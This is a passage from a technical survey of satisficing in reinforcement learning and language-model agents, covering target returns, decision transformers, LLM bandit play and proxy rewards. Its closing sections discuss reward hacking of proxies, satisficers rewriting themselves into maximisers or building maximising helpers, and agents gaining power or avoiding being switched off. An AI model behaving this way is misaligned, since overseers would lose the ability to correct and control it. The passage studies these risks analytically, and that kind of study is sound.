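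Discounting can cause a similar mismatch. A perfect 200-step episode with a reward of 1 per step has an undiscounted return of 200, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted return from the start is 87. If the designer sets ℵ_G in undiscounted units, even accurate discounted estimates will look far too low.

RS² is only partly a satisficer. Its network learns with DQN's usual update, which assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action next. The target controls exploration, and once the agent reaches it, the agent takes the actions with the highest estimated values.

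Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS² on two tasks and averaged 100 simulations for each method. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. RS² outperformed DQN throughout training, both with and without random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Its lead was most noticeable in the early episodes.

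The target return, ℵ_G, was 195, the task's official threshold for success. Since the maximum is 200, a policy that meets this target is within 2.5% of the best possible. Satisficing and maximising are almost the same goal here, so the experiment can't show whether accepting a clearly lower return would reduce the exploration needed. DQN's exploration schedule may also have contributed to RS²'s early lead. DQN began with entirely random actions and reduced them gradually until the final episode, whereas RS² could explore less as soon as its returns improved.

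The Pyramid task is a navigation problem with four actions, six steps and 49 possible end points, only one of which has a reward. Tsuboya and colleagues tested one version where the rewarded end point is easy to reach by chance and one where it is hard to reach. RS² learned both quickly, and did better than DQN and DQN with RND when the reward was hard to find. In that version, RS² reached an average return of about 0.8 by episode 100,000, while DQN with RND took until about episode 200,000.

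RS² searched widely for the first 50,000 episodes and then narrowed its search quickly. DQN with RND didn't narrow its search even after it had reached a similar return. But Tsuboya and colleagues fixed its rate of random actions at 10% for the whole run, so some of its exploration would have continued regardless of what it learned. A baseline that reduced random actions as its return improved would have made the comparison fairer.

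The target in the Pyramid task was 1, the highest possible return. The agent gained from knowing in advance how much it could earn, as a bandit agent does when its target lies between the two best means. The result suggests that knowing the highest possible return can help a DQN agent decide when to explore. The experiment doesn't test the other benefit of satisficing, which comes from being indifferent between several good enough policies.

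### BA-RVF: a tolerance instead of a target

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that accepts actions close enough to the best, using a near-optimality tolerance instead of a fixed ℵ. The agent extends the work on satisficing Thompson sampling and simplified models described earlier, but doesn't need to plan with a model of the environment.

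The starting point is randomized value functions (RVF), an algorithm in which the agent's network represents uncertainty about the best possible action values. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one plausible set of values and always takes the action with the highest value in that set. Different draws lead it to try different long-term plans.

The new algorithm, BA-RVF, draws several sets of values and calculates action probabilities from them at every step. It uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a method from the theory of data compression, to limit how much its choices depend on information about the true values while keeping the values of those choices close to the best. The penalty for an action is the square of its shortfall in value from the best action, and a parameter β sets the penalty's weight. With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and with a very large β it behaves like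 RVF.

In one draw, the actions from the start of this section have values of 4 and 8, so their penalties are 16 and 0. With β = 0.1, the first pass of the calculation gives the worse action a probability of about 17%. If the network's values are half as large, the penalty drops to 4 and the probability rises to 40%. If the network adds 100 to both values, nothing changes. A tolerance, unlike a fixed target, therefore still works after a uniform shift, but not after a change of scale.

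This helps explain why β needs tuning for each problem, a weakness that Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge. β isn't in units of reward, so a designer can't translate a requirement such as "at least 80% of the best return" into a value of β without running the agent.

The BA-RVF experiments used two MiniGrid environments, in which the agent sees only part of the grid. One was an empty room with a single goal. The other was a corridor with several goals, with larger rewards at more distant goals. Each agent trained for 100,000 frames, with 8 random seeds in the room and only 3 in the corridor. The corridor is the better test of satisficing, because an agent can stop at a nearby goal instead of exploring further for a larger reward.

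A third environment, ConfluenceSwim, joins three rivers at a common starting point. Swimming up the river with the strongest current takes the most exploration and earns the largest reward. Outcomes varied with β, and some agents settled for an easier river with a smaller reward. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a deep-learning agent can give up reward for an easier search.

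With one value of β, BA-RVF also reached the best policy faster than RVF did. Arumugam and colleagues had seen the same effect in bandits. But here they compared several BA-RVF agents with one RVF agent and could pick the best value of β after seeing the results. A fair estimate of the speedup would include the training needed to find that value. BA-RVF also needs more computation per step than RVF.

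Arumugam and colleagues describe the two MiniGrid tasks as unit tests and leave large-scale tests to future work. They also leave open how much less data an agent needs when it satisfices. Their experiments show that β can produce a range of behaviours but don't establish that satisficing reliably reduces exploration.

### Capping the values themselves

A newer method, *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025), applies "good enough" to the values the network learns from. It limits how much the value of the next state can contribute to an update. The limit is a running estimate of the returns the agent has achieved from that state, plus a margin of 0.5. Four small networks learn this way, and a larger network then learns to reproduce their average. The last stage is ordinary Double DQN training, so the finished agent is a maximiser.

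Capping makes the updates less noisy but causes underestimation. If an update would use a value of 4 or 12 with equal probability, the average is 8 and the variance is 16. A cap at 8 changes the 12 to 8, which cuts the variance to 4 but also lowers the average to 6.

In CartPole with a maximum of 500 steps, Sat-EnQ's average return over ten seeds was 354, compared with 249 for DQN and 287 for Double DQN. Half of DQN's runs ended with less than half the best possible return, but none of Sat-EnQ's did. When Çiftçi removed the cap from the small networks, half of Sat-EnQ's runs fell below that level too. The cap seems to have mattered in this task, but ten short runs of 20,000 steps leave a lot of uncertainty.

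Acrobot gave the opposite result. The agent has to swing a two-part arm above a line, and random movements rarely succeed. DQN succeeded in 95% of cases, with an average score of −80. Sat-EnQ failed every time, scoring the minimum of −500.

Çiftçi's explanation is that cautious updates prevented the exploration needed to find rare rewards. The cap may also have erased differences between actions. If two actions lead to states worth 4 and 8, and both values are capped at 3, they contribute equally to the updates and the network can't learn which action is better. This problem is worse for an agent that has only failed, because its cap is low.

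An extra penalty also makes the results harder to interpret. Çiftçi says it discourages values above the cap, but the published formula penalises values below it. If the code follows the formula, the penalty pushed the networks' estimates for every action up towards the same number.

Capping the reward itself doesn't prevent such failures either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO, which learns a policy directly, and rewarded them for relieving three artificial needs as well as for completing a task. The total reward from relieving needs could not exceed 0.75. In one version, the agents also had an action that reset their needs without helping with the task. With this action available, they solved DoorKey, a grid puzzle, in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

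Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the puzzle, and in every one, solving it earned more than an agent could get by ignoring it. The best policy would therefore have solved the puzzle, but PPO didn't find it, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. These agents were maximisers with a bounded reward, so the experiment isn't a direct test of satisficing. It does show that a trained network can fall far short of the best policy for its reward, even in a small environment.

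## Judge decision rules that are learned, including language-model agents

People designed all the rules considered so far, even in RS² and the other deep-learning agents, where the network only supplied numbers to the rule. Training can also produce the rule itself, with the target appearing only in the reward, the network's input or a prompt. The bandit theorems then apply only if the learned rule behaves like the one in the proof, and that has to be checked.

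### Training on a pass mark

An obvious way to train a satisficer is to give a reward of 1 if the return reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the target is 10, and the agent can either get 9 for certain or take a gamble with a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0. The safe option never reaches the target and the gamble reaches it 30% of the time, so training favours the gamble, even though its average return is only 3.

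If ℵ = 10 were a target for the mean, neither option would meet it, so SAT-UCB would maximise instead and choose the safe option, with its reward of 9. Pass/fail training can't produce this choice because it scores 9 and 0 equally, as failures. Lowering the pass mark to 9 reverses the preference, because the safe option then always passes.

Training with a pass mark maximises the chance of passing rather than stopping at a good enough pass rate, so it keeps pushing a policy that passes 95% of the time towards one that passes 99%. Two options have the same expected reward only if they pass equally often. With a pass mark of 9, a guaranteed score of 9 and a guaranteed score of 20 both earn a reward of 1, so the agent may learn to choose either, depending on which one early training happened to favour.

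Developers often train language models in a similar way, by generating many answers, keeping the ones that pass a test, and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and proves that it can't lower the success rate if the imitation is exact. But it can lower the average return, because success only means passing the test. Suppose the test is reaching 10, and a model starts out choosing the safe 9 and the gamble equally often. Every episode that passes is a gamble, so a model that imitates those episodes will always gamble. This raises its pass rate from 15% to 30% but lowers its average return from 6 to 3.

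Russo warns that applying a threshold to returns can speed up improvement but lead away from the true objective. A designer can detect this by recording the average return alongside the pass rate.

### What imitating successes does to a policy

Even if success is exactly what the designer wants, one round of imitating successes doesn't produce the best policy. Suppose two arms succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and the data contain 50 pulls of each. The better arm succeeds about 45 times and the worse one about 25 times. A model that imitates the successes picks the better arm 64% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. That is above the 70% success rate in the data but well below the 90% it would get by always picking the better arm.

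Russo shows that the gain depends on how much the choice of action affects success. In a bandit, the success rate rises by a fraction equal to

(standard deviation of the arms' success rates / their mean)²,

with each arm weighted by how often the original policy plays it. In the example this is (0.2/0.7)², or about 8%, which takes the success rate from 70% to 76%. The same number measures how far the policy has moved from the original. A developer can therefore compare the old and new models on the successful episodes and estimate the improvement without running the new model.

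Imitation hardly changes the policy when the arms are almost equally good, whether or not they meet the target. In Russo's example, the arms succeed with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, and imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The trained model could be mistaken for a satisficer with ℵ = 0.49, which would accept either arm. But the policy would change just as little if the arms' success rates were 0.0505 and 0.0495, far below that target.

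Repeating the procedure makes it much less cautious. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the 0.9 arm over the 0.5 arm by 1.8, so the better arm's share of choices rises from 50% to 64% after one round, 76% after two, and 95% after five. Nothing in the procedure makes it settle at a success rate of, say, 0.75, so a developer who wants that has to stop training at the right moment.

### Asking for a particular return

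A decision transformer takes the target return as an input, so the designer can change the target without retraining. It uses the same kind of network as a language model. The network learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the recent states and actions and the return earned over the rest of the episode. When the trained network is used, the designer enters the desired return, and the program subtracts the reward received after each step. This is the hard update described earlier, except that the network has learned from examples how to act on the remaining target.

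*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the target is hard to choose. If it is too low, the network may imitate mediocre episodes, and if it is too high, the network has to act on a request unlike any in its data.

Asking for a return of 1 in the two-arm example has the same effect as imitating successes, so the agent averages 0.76. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula for a network with unlimited data and capacity. If the designer asks for return g, the probability of action a in state s is

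π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s),

where β is the policy that produced the data. The network starts from how often each action occurs in the data and favours those that were most likely to lead to g. It doesn't compare the actions' average returns.

In one of their examples, one arm always pays slightly less than 1, say 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the designer asks for a return of 1, the agent always chooses the second arm and averages 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return selects actions whose returns have a high upper tail, but may not have a high average.

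Asking for 0.9 solves the problem in that case, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good arm succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, and a poor arm succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both arms contribute the same number of successes, so an agent asked for a return of 1 picks them equally often and averages 0.5. Asking for 0.9 doesn't help here, because every recorded return is 0 or 1.

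Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here ε is the maximum chance at each step that the reward or next state differs from the usual one, α is the minimum share of episodes with the requested return from any starting state, and H is the number of steps. For a ten-step task with α = 0.1, the bound is 1,200ε. If rewards are at most 1 per step, ε = 0.01 makes the bound useless, since it allows a shortfall of 12. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.12.

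In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero and an ideal network always reaches a requested return that the data cover. A decision transformer is then a learned exact-target rule, and it works well with moderate targets because the data usually contain more episodes that reach them.

High targets can be much harder to learn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a predictable task in which one branch offers higher rewards, but the policy that generated the data rarely collected them. For most requested returns, the agent then takes the other branch, where those returns were more common in the data. To learn to take the better branch in a task of H steps, the network needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, or ten billion for a 20-step task. A method that learns action values only needs enough examples of each step. This is less of a problem for a satisficer with a moderate target,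 since the worse branch can still provide that return.

### Separating skill from luck

In the examples with gambles, the network fails because it learns from lucky episodes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this in a game where one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the designer asks for a return of 1, the agent takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data wouldn't help. Paster and colleagues say that the problem doesn't show up in most standard benchmarks because they are deterministic or nearly so.

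Their solution, ESPER, has three steps:

1. Sort the recorded episodes into groups, in such a way that knowing an episode's group doesn't help to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions.
2. Label each episode with the average return of its group.
3. Train the network to predict actions from the state and this average.

In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, each arm would ideally get its own group, labeled with that arm's success rate. Asking for 0.9 would then select the better arm every time. The requested value is now a target for the mean, like ℵ in the bandit theorems.

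Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a standard decision transformer and the value-based method CQL. The table shows each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

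The results come from only three training runs per method, but in the gambling game and Connect Four the differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

An opponent's mistakes can mislead the network in the same way as luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses a version of the decision transformer that learns from worst-case returns, so that high returns against a weak opponent don't count as evidence of good play. Those worst-case returns are accurate only if the game involves no chance.

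### Whether the target has any effect

A decision transformer can also miss its target return because it gives that target too little weight. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained one to control a simulated four-legged robot. Whatever return they requested, the robot earned much more, so the remaining target ended up far below zero. When they inspected the network, they found that it gave the requested return very little weight compared with the robot's state.

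Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the network to process the requested return separately, so that it always affects the choice of action. This reduced the average distance between requested and actual returns by 55% in simulated robot tasks and 34% in Atari games.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured the gap between requested and achieved returns on nine datasets from three robot tasks. The tests requested returns across the whole range and ran 30 episodes for each request. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the standard decision transformer typically missed the requested return by about 21 points. In HalfCheetah, the running task, its return hardly depended on the request.

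Two newer versions, QT and QCS, use estimated action values to earn higher returns than the standard version. However, they miss their targets by about 34 and 33 points, because the value estimates push them towards the best actions whatever the target. Changes that help an agent maximise returns can therefore make it worse at following a target.

Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, penalises the network if raising the request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or if lowering it leads to one with a higher estimate. It missed the request by 9 points on average and achieved the highest total return across the nine datasets. Underestimated values like those that caused trouble for Dumas's agents would change the size of the penalty, but would trigger it wrongly only if they also put the actions in the wrong order. Yang and Zhang prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the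 method becomes a maximiser if the designer requests an extremely high return.

These scores count overshooting as an error, which is right for an exact target but not for a satisficer. The four-legged robot missed its targets badly but still earned at least as much as its designers requested. A plot of actual against requested returns shows whether the network responds to the target. A flat line means the network ignores the target, even if the line lies above every target the designer cares about.

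### Networks that learn how to explore

In meta-learning, a network trains on many different bandits and learns a general way of exploring. Its weights are fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new bandit only by remembering its choices and rewards. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a network should end up close to the Bayes-optimal rule, which earns the highest expected reward over the mix of bandits used in training. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this on several prediction and bandit tasks. The trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure, so each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

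A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring when the future reward it expects to gain from new information no longer exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. The expected gain depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.6 every time, and a new arm has a 30% chance of always giving 1 and a 70% chance of always giving 0. With T rounds left, staying with the known arm yields 0.6T, while trying the new arm once and then playing the better of the two yields 0.72T − 0.42 on average. Trying the new arm is therefore worthwhile if at least four rounds are left. If the chance that the new arm is good is only 1%, trying it is worthwhile only if at least 149 rounds are left.

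An agent with 100 rounds left and a 1% chance of finding a better arm would therefore settle for 0.6 immediately. It would look like a satisficer with a target of 0.6 or below, but it would explore if it had 200 rounds left.

*Learning Not to Learn* (2020) trained 400 networks on bandits with one predictable arm and one uncertain arm, varying the length of the runs and the amount of uncertainty. Some networks learned to explore and others always chose the predictable arm, in line with the Bayes-optimal strategy for each setting.

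Other results fit this account less well. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a network trained only to earn reward beat Thompson sampling in a three-arm bandit. As expected, it explored much less usefully if each bandit came up only a few times or if its memory was too short. But it kept exploring even when training gave no weight to future episodes, which should have removed any incentive to explore for their benefit. Designers therefore have to measure how much a network explores, because they can't reliably predict it from the training objective alone.

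These experiments didn't give the networks a target. A designer could train a meta-learned satisficer in simulation, where the arms' true means are known, by capping the reward for each choice at ℵ. With ℵ = 0.6, the network would gain no extra reward by looking for a 0.8 arm once it had reliably identified a 0.6 arm. Its learned rule would still depend on the bandits and run lengths used in training, so this method wouldn't guarantee constant satisficing regret over longer runs.

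### Language models in bandits

Language models often explore poorly without special training. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier evidence. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) found that models needed careful prompting to explore well, though some prompts worked with GPT-4. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' play, but less than supervised training on examples did.

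Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In each round, the model saw how often it had played each arm and the arm's average reward, then reasoned in writing before choosing. Training used bandits with five arms and 50 rounds. There were four training methods:

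- **Supervised:** the model imitates written examples of the UCB calculation, a maximising rule like UCB1.
- **Bandit reward:** reinforcement learning on the rewards from the arms.
- **Regret-based reward:** reinforcement learning on how close the chosen arm's true mean is to the best one, which removes the luck from the training signal.
- **UCB-matching reward:** reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the model makes the same choice as UCB, and 0 otherwise.

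The researchers then tested the models on 64 bandits for 300 rounds, six times as long as in training. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models on bandits of the type they trained on. The last column counts the runs in which the player never chose the best arm again after round 150.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Best arm abandoned by round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
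| Supervised | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Bandit reward | 1.01 | 80% | 3 of 64 |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| UCB-matching reward | 1.05 | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |

All four methods brought the model up to about the level of the standard algorithms. Chen and colleagues also found that the trained models tended to give up on the best arm too early, despite good average results. The counts are small, so the difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance. But a change in how often the model played the best arm also suggests this tendency. Before training, the share of rounds in which it did so varied widely across runs, with a single peak in the distribution. After training, it played the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, which is typical of a greedy player.

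The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. After training with the UCB-matching reward, the model nearly always cited a formula that resembles UCB, except that an arm's bonus depends only on how often the model has played it, so the bonus doesn't grow while the arm goes unplayed. With the study's UCB settings, the bonus for an arm with two pulls rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so after two disappointing pulls the model may never try the arm again.

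Chen and colleagues explain that UCB mostly plays the arm with the highest average once uncertainty has shrunk. A model can therefore match most of UCB's choices by being greedy, without learning when to explore. The correct formula appeared early in training, but the model often miscalculated, so training may have discarded the formula along with the mistakes.

The trained models still performed well on longer runs and with ten arms instead of five. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to other reward distributions more reliably than those trained with supervised learning. A supervised model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made arithmetic mistakes with negative rewards and then didn't use its own results. In one type of bandit, 78% of its choices differed from the arm it had just calculated to be best. All the methods did worse when noisier rewards made the best arm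 harder to identify.

The smaller model hardly learned to find the best arm from bandit or regret-based rewards, but improved a lot when it had UCB to imitate. With the UCB-matching reward, it abandoned the best arm by round 150 in 17% of runs.

### Stopping early and satisficing

The trained models stopped exploring early, but Chen and colleagues hadn't given them a target. A satisficer stops exploring once it has found something good enough. A greedy player stops because it doesn't value information, so it may settle on an arm with a mean of 0.2 when the user needs 0.6.

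Training can produce real satisficing if the reward scale is fixed. Chen and colleagues left one family of bandits out of training because a model could solve them by trying arms in turn until one averaged above 0.5. Such a model would have learned 0.5 as an aspiration level from its training data, and that level, like any other fixed target, would fail on a new reward scale.

The most direct test is to change only the stated target. Changing the number of rounds helps identify an agent that stops because more information wouldn't be worth gathering.

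| Reason for stopping | Higher target | More rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| The option is good enough | Explores longer | No change |
| The agent is greedy | No change | No change |
| More information isn't worth its cost | No change | Explores longer |

However, a stated target may also give the agent information. A model told to aim for 0.9 could infer that some arm yields a reward of 0.9, and even a maximiser would then explore longer. The prompt should therefore describe the possible rewards separately and state that the target doesn't indicate what is attainable. Another check is to add the same constant to the rewards, the described range and the target, which shouldn't change a satisficer's behaviour.

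In longer tasks, a higher target usually takes more work, so a longer run doesn't prove that the agent is using the target to decide when to stop. A better test changes the target but starts the agent from the same position each time. For example, a coding agent could start with a program that passes 85% of its tests. If the user needs 80%, a satisficer should submit the program as is, and if the user needs 90%, it should keep working. An agent that submits in both cases stops too soon when the target is 90%, and one that keeps working in both cases does unnecessary work when the target is 80%. The same design works for a research agent that already has five good sources and needs either four or eight.

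Deciding when to stop is harder in these tasks than in a bandit because the agent may have to judge for itself whether its work meets the target. If it overestimates its work, it will stop too soon even if it is trying to satisfice. Giving the agent the true test results in some runs would distinguish errors of judgement from a poor stopping rule.

An agent may also follow a target at first and stop following it later. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models did this in long simulated tasks, some of which required keeping several quantities near set levels. The models often began well, then switched to increasing a single quantity without limit, and usually didn't recover. This is evidence about exact targets and multiple goals, so it doesn't show that a model would fail to meet a simple minimum. It does mean that a short test can miss a failure that appears only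 in a long run.

### A human experiment

People don't always explore more when their targets are higher, either. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports four studies in which 543 participants played a three-arm bandit presented as investment decisions. In the first study, the arms paid $25, $20 and $15 on average, with each payout within $10 of its arm's average. The researchers told some participants to aim for more than $25 a round and others for more than $20.

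RS would sample the worst arm more often with the higher target, because no arm averages more than $25 and so it would keep exploring. Participants with the higher target instead chose the worst arm less often, an average of 7.9 times in 50 rounds compared with 9.9 for the others. They chose the best arm more often, 29.1 times compared with 26.3.

The researchers suggest that people sort results into successes and failures. With a target of $25, the worst arm almost always fails, so people soon learn to avoid it. With a target of $20, the worst arm succeeds about 30% of the time, which makes it harder to tell apart from the others. RS doesn't lose information in this way because it keeps the size of each surplus or shortfall. An agent trained on a pass mark might have the same problem as people, since it receives only passes and failures.

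The instructions presented the target as a previous manager's average earnings, so participants with the higher target also learned that $25 a round was attainable. That information, rather than the aspiration itself, may explain some of the difference. The researchers also say that the result may not hold for targets above what any arm offers, or for targets so low that every arm meets them.

The higher target became a disadvantage when the arms changed. In the second study, the worst arm became the best after round 30, and the other two became worse. Over the next 20 rounds, participants with the higher target chose the new best arm an average of 5.0 times, compared with 7.5 for the others, and earned slightly less. In a longer version with 50 rounds after the change, they eventually caught up and chose the new best arm more often than the others. A learned rule could show the same pattern,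 so a test with fixed rewards could make a high target look better than it would be in a changing environment.

### Keeping a written rule around a language model

A designer can let a bandit algorithm make some decisions instead of the language model. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes systems in which a bandit algorithm chooses the prompt, the tool or the model for each request. SAT-UCB or SELECT could make these choices. For example, if a support system has five possible prompts and needs to resolve 80% of requests, each prompt is an arm and ℵ is 0.8.

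The written rule is then the one in the theorem, but the theorem's other assumptions still have to hold. The mix of requests must be stable, one answer must not affect later requests, and success rates must stay the same, though they may change if the provider updates the model. The guarantee also covers only the choice of prompt. How long the model works on a request, and when it accepts an answer as good enough, still depend on what it learned in training.

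## Check whether protection against a flawed reward carries over

The theorems about satisficing assume that the measured reward is the right one, but most designers have only a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what they want. For example, a support system can raise its count of resolved requests by closing requests without solving them. Many researchers study targets because they hope an agent that optimizes a proxy less hard will do less harm. This can work in a bandit, depending on the errors in the proxy and how the agent chooses among the arms that meet the target.

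### How the highest proxy selects for error

Suppose each arm's proxy reward is its true value plus an error that is the same on every pull, so extra pulls don't average it out. An arm can have a high proxy reward because its true value is high or because its error is large and positive, and maximising the proxy favours both kinds of arm.

In a bandit with 1,000 arms, suppose the proxy is accurate for 990, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other ten are flawed, with a proxy of 2 regardless of their true value. A maximiser always ends up with a flawed arm. A satisficer that picks at random among arms with a proxy of at least ℵ = 0.8 chooses from 198 accurate arms and ten flawed ones, so it has about a 5% chance of picking a flawed arm.

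| Rule | Chance of a flawed arm | Average true value if flawed arms are worth 0 | Average true value if flawed arms are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arm, no target | 1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ℵ = 0.5 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| ℵ = 0.8 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| ℵ = 0.9 | 9% | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| ℵ = 0.99 | 50% | 0.50 | −4.53 |
| Maximising | 100% | 0 | −10 |

A target of 0.9 is about right if the flawed arms are merely worthless, and much too high if they do damage. The designer can't tell from the proxy which case applies.

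A satisficer's advantage over a maximiser grows with the number of arms. If each arm has a 1% chance of being flawed, a maximiser picks a flawed one about 10% of the time with ten arms, 63% with 100, and almost always with 1,000. An arm that passes ℵ = 0.8 has a 5% chance of being flawed, however many arms there are.

With milder errors, the satisficer does worse than the maximiser. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The arm with the highest proxy out of 1,000 then has an average proxy of about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. A random arm with a proxy above the target ℵ = 2 has an average proxy of 2.6, of which 1.3 is true value and 1.3 is error. The satisficer therefore selects less error but also gets 1.0 less true value. Although the maximiser's true value is only half its proxy, no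 target would give a higher true value on average.

So a target raises true value only if very high proxy rewards come from errors more often than from real successes. This requires extreme errors to be more common than extreme true values, as they were with the ten flawed arms.

How the agent picks among passing arms matters just as much. Simple-Sat plays the arm with the highest average, so in this example it would choose a flawed arm. SELECT takes its candidates from a maximising algorithm, which leads it towards the same arms. A learner that tries arms in random order and keeps the first one that passes has only the 5% risk. Once any of these learners settles on a passing arm, its satisficing regret stops growing, even if the arm is flawed, because regret is calculated from the proxy. A designer can detect the flaw only by measuring true value separately.

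### Meeting a target by maximising

In a bandit, a harmful option is just another arm. An agent with a long task may be able to collect resources, avoid being switched off or build other agents, and policies that do these things can still meet a modest target. If a satisficer picks at random among the policies that meet the target, its chance of picking a harmful one is the share of those policies that are harmful. That share was 5% in the bandit example only because of how the example was set up.

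Stuart Armstrong pointed out one such route in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). An agent that maximises some quantity achieves, on average, at least as much of it as one that satisfices. A satisficer that can modify itself can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser, and it may well do so if that is easier than working out a suitable plan.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an average of at least 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her average is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 to get 10, which would raise her average to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

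Sally's problem comes from judging each move by the original target. If she chose a whole policy at the start, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to change her own code. Aspiration rescaling also leads her to refuse it, since a target of 9 is at the top of her range before the toss and so becomes 10 after a win. Both approaches remove the need for self-modification in this example, but they still allow it, and an agent that already has a good enough plan may still be indifferent between that plan and becoming a maximiser.

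Several commenters preferred to put the limit inside the agent's utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. This changes how the agent values gambles. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips has a mean of 10, which meets a target of 9 for the mean, but the same gamble is worth only 0.009 if each outcome is capped at 9. An agent with capped utility is still a maximiser, though, and Armstrong worries that it would obsessively count its paperclips to become ever more certain that it has nine.

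Another comment raises the possibility that a satisficer builds a maximising helper, which keeps gathering resources after the satisficer has reached its target. These comments show that a target alone doesn't rule out such plans, though not how likely the plans are. Whether an agent picks one depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

### Do satisficers tend to gain power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that many decision rules favour power for the same reason. In one example, Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four.

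If a satisficer has a target of 5 and picks at random between the two outcomes that pass, it always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, it survives half the time. Its average survival rate is two-thirds, the same as the maximiser's.

Survival is favored because it leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive as seeking power, since it keeps more options open. They extend the result to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, provided the larger set of outcomes contains enough counterparts of the smaller one. In an online summary, Turner says this includes satisficers "as I formalized them", meaning those that pick at random among acceptable options.

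This claim is weaker than it may sound, because a rule that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time. The theorem therefore shows only that having a target doesn't push a satisficer away from power, not that a satisficer pushes towards it. The theorem also counts goals by shuffling utilities among outcomes, and designers don't choose goals that way. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

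Still, the argument identifies a risk that can't be tested in a bandit. The paper shows that a bandit learner with five actions is also more likely to settle on one of the other four than on any particular action, but this is harmless because choosing an arm doesn't change which options are available later. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals defined over final screens require the agent to leave.

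Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, but that a better explorer could. A satisficer that looks harmless in a small test may therefore not have found the more powerful options yet.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

Jobst Heitzig's group, SatisfIA, wants this choice to be based on explicit safety criteria. Dima and colleagues' algorithm leaves freedom in the choice of actions, which they use to apply such criteria, and they suggest two in particular.

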